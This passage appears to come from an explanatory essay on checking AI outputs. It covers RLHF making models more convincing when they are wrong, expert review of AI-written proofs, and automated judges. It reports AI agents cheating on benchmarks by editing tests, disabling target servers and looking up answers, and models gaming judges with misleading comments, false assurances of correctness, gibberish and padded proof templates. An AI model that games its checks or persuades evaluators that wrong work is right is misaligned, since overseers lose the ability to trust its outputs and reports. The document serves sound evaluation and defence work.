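Developers of language models use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

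The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

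For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated how the students checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

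| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

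Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, for instance by defending answer A and then switching to B. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented better evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first of these tests before training but could pass all of them afterward.

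Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

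The study used small models that are now old, and its evaluators had little time. Wen and colleagues did not test more expert reviewers. Still, their results suggest that developers who read a few outputs to confirm that a model has improved may be misled too.

If half of all programs are correct and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones, the programming study's false-positive rates imply that 73% of approved programs are correct before training and 63% after. If only one program in 20 is correct, the figures fall to 12% and 8%. Approval in a ten-minute review is therefore weak evidence for a rare discovery, even when nobody has optimized against the reviewer.

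*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. In the same test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This evidence is less direct than Wen and colleagues' because it measures how a model writes, not whether people accept its mistakes.

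A search can select for persuasiveness without any training. If a team generates ten proofs and submits the one that convinces its own experts, it has run a best-of-n search with those experts as the evaluator, so their approval is no longer an independent check.

### Experts reading research proofs

The First Proof questions tested specialists with more time and much harder material. Scientific American described most of the first submissions as "very convincing nonsense". According to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its answer to the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind within a week, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

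Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, as judged by a majority of the experts. They ran two versions of the agent and counted the better answer to each problem. Both versions returned nothing for the other four. The team recruited the experts itself, and some had ties to Google.

On five of the six problems, the experts agreed unanimously. On the other, Problem 8, five of seven accepted the proof. Three outside specialists had approved it before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had doubts, so the team asked for more opinions. Feng and colleagues compared the reports and found that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. None had found an error, but most thought two of the steps were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof with such gaps is "publishable after minor revisions", which was the standard for a correct answer.

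On the seventh problem, one version of Aletheia failed in a more dangerous way. It argued that if a shape has a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed, then a number called its Euler characteristic must be even. This is easy to believe for a shape made of finitely many pieces, since the symmetry pairs them off. A shape with infinitely many pieces may still have an Euler characteristic, but nobody can calculate it by counting pieces, so pairing them off doesn't prove that it is even. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed". The experts caught it with help from an official commentary that warned of this fallacy.

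*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal process the organizers then set up. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and gave the 39 solutions random animal names. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the solutions, and two or three experts read each one. At least one system solved seven of the problems.

The organizers gave the referees a test to separate minor from major revisions. A gap in a proof needed only a minor revision if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix. This test would probably have narrowed the disagreement over Aletheia's eighth proof.

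The referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in detail but rushed through the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Two solutions to the third problem relied on a pair of lemmas that appear in none of the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. A hurried reader who checks a few easy steps will find them correct and may trust the rest.

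First Proof (2026) reports that by October 2026, the best system had solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch. Wrong answers could now receive negative scores, while answers that admitted to being partial scored zero on correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring makes the work of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

These experts were judging solutions to problems that somebody had already solved, an advantage that a judge of a new discovery lacks. Thirty of them worked for two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, reviewing the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 working days. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 results that had needed repairs, besides the three withdrawals.

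### Experts choosing between research proposals

Experts agree much less when they judge whether an idea is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the preference implied by one researcher's scores matched another's only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion.

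The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals from this confident group in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, though with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A stricter estimate of human agreement, which requires a second researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

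Each label behind the 77% is one confident researcher's opinion, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which proposal was better, so the figure does not show how accurate expert judgment is. It also excludes the close calls, where a judge most needs help.

The researchers may have needed more time. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time might have prevented many of these. But they attributed another 23% to different expectations about what would work and 21% to different views of what matters, and rereading the proposal wouldn't resolve those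 disagreements.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) found even less consensus. Three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 model-written proposals with one derived from a published paper. All three gave the same verdict on only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the question. Three people choosing at random between "better", "worse" and "tie" would all agree 11% of the time. An expert's enthusiasm for an untested idea is therefore very weak evidence of a discovery.

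### Can people learn from the result?

If a result is a real discovery, perhaps people should be able to understand it and use it themselves. There are several encouraging examples.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, worked on cap sets, which are collections of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It produced short programs instead of lists of points, so mathematicians could read the code to see how each construction worked.

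One program built a set of 12-coordinate vectors that mathematicians use to assemble larger cap sets. The researchers noticed that the set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within each of four groups of three. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which reduced the choices from 531,441 individual vectors to 14,641 classes of vectors that are rotations of one another. The narrower search found better constructions and helped raise the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

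Go players also learned from programs. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own. Professionals now study and play the new ones. In 2023, Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play rose after AlphaGo and that players tried more new moves. Some of the rise may reflect players memorizing the choices of programs similar to the one that rated them, although those programs do beat all human players.

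Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They extracted patterns from its neural network and kept those that were absent from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AlphaZero's ideas rather than practice.

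However, people can learn exploits too. A Go expert learned the ring attack on KataGo, and the Motif agent's hallucination trick in NetHack is easy to explain. An explanation helps only if it shows that the score came from doing what the task's owner wanted. FunSearch's symmetry is especially good evidence because the researchers used it to find a better result, which an explanation invented after the fact probably wouldn't have let them do.

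A true result may also be hard to explain. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as code partly because, as Fukui recounts, he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within days others had cut the proof to about 113,000 lines, but a 265-page guide for human readers still left thirteen of its hypotheses unproved. Layzell's capacitor-free oscillators worked, although he could not say exactly how. Anyone who insisted on an explanation would have rejected both. Reviewers can more reasonably treat a missing explanation as a reason for stricter tests of other kinds, such as running a proof checker or measuring a circuit on another bench.

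### A review protocol

The review should start with people from outside the project, for the same reason that a team shouldn't grade its own best-of-n selection. *ProofCouncil* (2026) sent one solution to three outside experts because one of its own authors had contributed the open problem that the system appeared to solve. Reviewers should also be free to decline work outside their field, as they could in the expert review for *RMA* (2026), another mathematics system.

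The organizer should give reviewers the task and the written criteria but hide the score. The score is the evidence in doubt, and reviewers who know it may let it influence their judgment, so that it is counted twice. Hiding who or what produced the output also helps. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found serious errors in his own work years after publishing it. According to Fukui, he explained that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound work if they know that a machine produced it.

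Before giving a verdict, each reviewer should write down how the output works in their own words, not copy the model's account, because such accounts misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. The reviewer should first check the step the explanation depends on most and open every source cited for it. They should also use the explanation to make a prediction, such as which change would make the output fail, and someone should test it. If a reviewer can't explain how the output works, they should say so, and the output goes on to the stricter tests.

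Fukui's experience shows why a bare verdict is not enough. He submitted a claimed proof about magic squares, and a reviewer rejected it as implausible without looking for an error, advising him to formalize it in Lean. The proof did have a gap, but Fukui found it only by following that advice. A reviewer who relies on plausibility will usually be right about surprising claims, since most are wrong, but will also reject real discoveries.

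Reviewers should submit their verdicts separately, then discuss them and record any changes. Separate verdicts keep one confident reviewer from settling the matter early, and the discussion lets someone point out a misreading. The final report should include each dissenting opinion and the reason for it, because readers can't tell from "five of seven approved" whether the other two found a fatal error or, as with Aletheia's eighth proof, wanted more detail.

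Finally, the organizer mixes in unlabeled ordinary outputs from an earlier version of the system or from people. Wen and colleagues could see the effect of training only because the same evaluators had also judged the untrained model. Some of these outputs should be ones the organizer already knows are wrong, to measure the reviewers' error rate. If a reviewer approves 6 of 20 wrong outputs, their false-positive rate is about 30%, although with so few cases it could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Giving all the reviewers the same 20 can also show whether they miss the same errors. If three reviewers each approve 30% of wrong outputs independently, all three will approve about 3% of them, which is fewer than one of the 20 on average. If all three approve the same four, adding a fourth reviewer with similar training will probably not help much.

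## Automated judges and how they are misled

A search can produce far more outputs than people have time to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts, which are records of what an AI agent wrote and did during a test. Many of the institute's transcripts run to dozens of pages. Training runs produce even more outputs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. A person reading one attempt a minute during working hours would need over 800 years to read them all.

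Evaluators give outputs, code and transcripts to a language model, often called a judge, and ask it how each score was achieved. A judge can be good at this, and one outperformed the other detectors in *EvilGenie*'s comparison. But judges also make mistakes, which a search can learn to exploit.

### What to tell the judge

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the prime numbers up to n, and the tests check n = 10, 50 and 100. All four of these programs pass.

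| Category | What the program does | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the evaluator | Alters the test script so that any answer passes | Repair the evaluator |
| Hard-coded answers | Returns 4, 15 and 25 for the three tested values | Test values the search can't see |
| Ordinary wrong solution | Checks divisibility only by 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it miscounts from n = 121 | Add larger tests |
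| Unusual valid solution | Calculates the count without finding most of the primes | Check it, and perhaps keep it |

The last program uses an old formula. For n = 100, it counts the 22 numbers up to 100 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, adds 4 for those primes themselves, and subtracts 1 because 1 is not prime, which gives 25. A judge asked only whether the code looks suspicious might well flag it, because the code never checks whether any large number is prime. A judge that must choose among four categories has to work out where the 25 came from.

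*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends several categories instead of a yes-or-no question, with worked examples of how to apply them. It advises making the judge cite the relevant lines of the transcript, which reduces false claims and shows a person where to look. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether models' answers match their reasoning, adds explicit contrasts between easily confused categories. Its judge must also distinguish an idea a model explored from one it settled on.

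A judge's instructions should say whether its job is to decide if an output is acceptable or to study the model's habits, because an attempted exploit can matter for one and not the other. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor that reads a coding model's internal states. The monitor flagged 14 responses that fixed rules had classed as honest by looking only at the final answer. A model judge found exploit-related passages in ten of the 14. In one, the coding model had decided on an exploit but stopped before submitting any code. Someone deciding whether to accept an output would have nothing to reject there, but someone studying the model's habits would want to count it.

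### A search through old transcripts

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used model judges to look for cheating in its past tests of AI agents. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a test. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was doing something wrong.

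In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the judges' instructions listed the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and included an "other" category for anything new. A separate flag marked cheating that had produced the successful solution. The judges also received the original score and information about the intended solution. Three models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

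| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, on known security flaws | Disabled the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

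CAISI found seven successful cheats in about 2,490 transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, where five models each attempted 498 tasks once. Someone who read 100 of those transcripts at random would have had about a one in four chance of seeing a cheat. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that fixing a few loopholes would prevent much of the cheating.

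Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the evaluator restores the test files before grading. Without the flag for successful cheating, CAISI would have had trouble telling which attempts had affected the results.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mainly recommends starting with a judge that flags too much, reading what it flags, and narrowing its instructions from there. Where judge models disagree, the rules are probably unclear. Some false alarms came from the tasks' own rules. CAISI had told agents not to look up additional details about a security flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Rewriting such rules reduced the false alarms.

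One of CAISI's suggestions for an overzealous judge is to flag every successful solution that differs from the expected one. This works as a first pass if a person reads the flags, but an automatic penalty would apply to every discovery, because every discovery differs from the expected solution.

CAISI also suggests making a judge part of the scoring when rule-breaking is common. The agents in the old transcripts had no chance to adapt to CAISI's judges, but a search that depends on a judge's verdict will keep whatever the judge wrongly approves.

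### A judge that believed the comments

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that searches for hard and varied programming puzzles. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, such as recursion or geometry. The system tries to fill an archive with as many combinations of skills as possible.

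In early experiments, the first model wrote simple, generic puzzles and described them as needing whatever skills it had been asked for. The labelling model then gave the puzzles labels that matched these descriptions. The system used these supposedly rare puzzles more often as examples when generating new ones, so the false descriptions spread.

Dharna and colleagues recount that the claims appeared in comments at the top of the code, and that the team solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments. In the original paper, Pourcel and colleagues say that they had the description written separately, without reference to the skills requested. In both accounts, the labels no longer depended on what the puzzle's author said about the puzzle. The same precaution makes sense for any judge of code, which can classify the program with the comments removed and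 then treat the author's explanation as a claim to check. Misleading function names would remain, so replacing those is worth trying too.

ACES measured difficulty in a way that was harder to fake. A model attempted each puzzle 50 times, and the system ran the answers to see how many worked. Pourcel and colleagues thought of a way to exploit this measure too, but never saw it happen.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier scored the responses, but the search found prompts so strange that the classifier mistook safe responses for unsafe ones, and the archive filled with useless prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that makes comparisons instead of giving scores, which was harder to fool.

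### More accurate and easier to fool

The ACES puzzles at least contained a plausible falsehood, but *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports judges that accepted gibberish.

One study tested verifiers that decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer. Verifiers based on fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average. For example, such rules can fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The rule-based verifiers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with more complicated answers.

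The researchers then had a small language model reconsider every answer that the rules rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 58.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1 using the rules alone. Hoping for a further gain, they fine-tuned the small judge, and its accuracy on a fixed set of answers improved. But after about 450 iterations of training against the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while the answers got worse. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge marked correct.

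Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of bogus answer. The table gives the results for one kind, which opens with a statement that the answer is correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Both cover only the difficult cases that the rules had rejected.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Fooled by the assurance |
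|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 68% | 49% | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| General-verifier | 90% | 86% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.2% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be under a search. General-verifier had the best recall in the study but was still fooled by this trick more than a fifth of the time, while xVerify was nearly as accurate and almost never fooled. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that judges which reason in writing are more vulnerable to text that disrupts that reasoning. If they are right, requiring a judge to give reasons could make it easier to mislead, but a bare verdict gives a person nothing to check.

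All of these judges were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and they are now old. Current models are probably much harder to fool with gibberish, but they may not be much harder to fool with subtler exploits.

### MiniMax's rising scores

The AI company MiniMax wanted its models to write olympiad-level proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check directly. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an early attempt with the company's M2 models. A single language model scored each proof against a marking scheme, and reinforcement learning raised the score. The training figures looked good for several hundred iterations.

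But when the researchers analysed the proofs, they found that the length had grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. Most proofs now followed one template, with numbered steps and a "Verification" section, even on problems where it made no sense. Phrases like "it can be shown" appeared in place of the hard part of the argument. The model had also learned the phrasings that this particular judge rewarded.

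MiniMax's *MaxProof* blog post describes how the company checked its training scores by rescoring the proofs with an independent method. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but no more than 0.3 from the second scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The training score alone would not have revealed this increase. MiniMax now monitors nine signals, including proof length, template use and the gap between training and evaluation scores.

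The company built a four-layer verifier for its next models, M3. Fixed rules first give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long. A language model then strips out standard openings and headings, so that the judges see mostly mathematics. Three judges score what remains. Two use a marking scheme, and the third just looks for errors. The final score is the lowest of the three. A persuasive but wrong proof that gets 7, 7 and 1 out of 7 therefore receives 1, whereas averaging would give it 5.

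MiniMax says that some of the largest gains came from an easily overlooked instruction telling the verifier to separate what is written in the proof from what the verifier worked out itself. Otherwise, a capable verifier can fill a gap in the argument without noticing and give the proof credit for the missing step.

With these changes and a search at test time, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold on both. The search drafts 32 proofs, repairs the most promising ones, and stops early only when two proofs have full marks, in case one is a false positive. It's hard to say how much of the result is due to the new verifier. The released model writes, checks and repairs proofs, and it learned all three skills from the same verifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues see this shared standard as an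 advantage because the parts work well together, but a mistake that the verifier makes consistently could pass through all three.

### What a strict judge throws away

Chen, Zhang and colleagues accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives. As in other searches, wrongly rejecting a candidate usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one. At the scale of Beam's training, a judge that wrongly approved one attempt in 10,000 would reward about 10,000 bad ones.

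This reasoning depends on correct answers being plentiful. If each of three judges independently accepts a correct proof 90% of the time, all three accept it 73% of the time. If four of the 32 drafts are correct, the chance of losing all four is about 0.5%. If only one is correct, as is usually the case in a search for discoveries, the chance of losing it is 27%.

Mistakes by automated judges are likely to harm unusual work most. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, asks a model for four verdicts on each proof and requires at least three acceptances. Its instructions allow the trivial omissions common in published papers but not real gaps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks for eight verdicts and requires all eight to be acceptances, because a single reading may miss a subtle error. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching the error, eight independent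 readings have a 94% chance of catching it at least once.

The next table applies both rules to invented acceptance rates. It assumes that a single reading accepts 95% of conventional correct proofs, 60% of unconventional correct ones and 20% of wrong ones, and that the readings are independent.

| Rule | Conventional correct proofs accepted | Unconventional correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
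|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Three of four | 99% | 48% | 2.7% |
| Eight of eight | 66% | 1.7% | 0.0003% |

Repeated readings by one model share many errors, so the real differences would be smaller. Still, someone who tested the unanimous rule only on conventional proofs would expect it to reject a third of the good ones, and would not know that it rejects nearly all original proofs.

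A sensible compromise is to use the strict rule for the score that drives the search and save the outputs on which the judges disagree. A proof that passes five of eight readings is a poor training example, but it may be well worth an expert's time to check.

### Measuring both kinds of error

To find both false positives and wrongly rejected discoveries, a person auditing a judge has to read some of the outputs it rejected as well as some it approved. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such an audit, although its verifiers are programs rather than language models. One author independently assessed 101 outputs that the verifiers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. The author attributed no case to an incorrect verifier and found no sign of reward hacking. With samples of this size, the true rate of such faults could still be about 3% among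 the accepted outputs and 4% among the rejected ones.

Discoveries are so rare that even a random sample of rejected outputs will seldom contain one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of ordinary honest solutions and 40% of unusual valid ones. If 5 of every 1,000 honest solutions are unusual, the judge's overall false alarm rate is about 2.2%, which looks excellent. Evaluators can detect the 40% rate only by collecting unusual valid solutions and testing the judge on them separately.

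Famous discoveries are bad test cases. Move 37 appears many times in a current model's training data, so the model will approve it from memory. Better test cases include results from after the model's training ended, and correct solutions that a specialist has written to be as unlike the official one as possible, as FrontierCode does for each task. Outputs that people first took for exploits and later accepted are especially valuable. The exploits in the test set should look as odd as the genuine discoveries, or the judge can score well just by flagging whatever is unfamiliar.

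The test set should also include attacks on the judge, such as comments that misdescribe the code, confident assurances and nonsense. If the judge will influence a search, the most informative test is a short trial run against it, with an independent scorer checking samples along the way. Huang and colleagues and MiniMax both detected their exploits by comparing the training reward with a second evaluation. It is also useful to have outsiders test the finished model. For example, Reflection had Gray Swan run its reward-hacking benchmark on Beam before release.

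### When to ask a person

A person should review some outputs regardless of the judge's verdict. These include the highest-scoring outputs, since both discoveries and the best exploits end up among them and there are few enough to read. They also include any output that the judge labels as unusual but valid, or can't categorize.

A person should also look at the code if several judges disagree, if changing a program's comments and names changes the verdict, or if the lines a judge cites don't support what it says about them. Software can do part of this last check by confirming that the quoted text exists. Disputes about what the task allowed have to go to the task's owner, because rereading the transcript won't settle them. The owner should also decide whether a valid result is worth pursuing, since the models in *TASTE* agreed with experts on that question less often than experts agreed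 with each other.

A person should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag, and keep adding to it, since a small sample can easily miss the judge's errors. CAISI recommends storing the labels from human review and using them to validate later versions of the judge. The verdicts that people overturn are the most useful to keep, because each one identifies an exploit or a valid solution that the judge misclassified.
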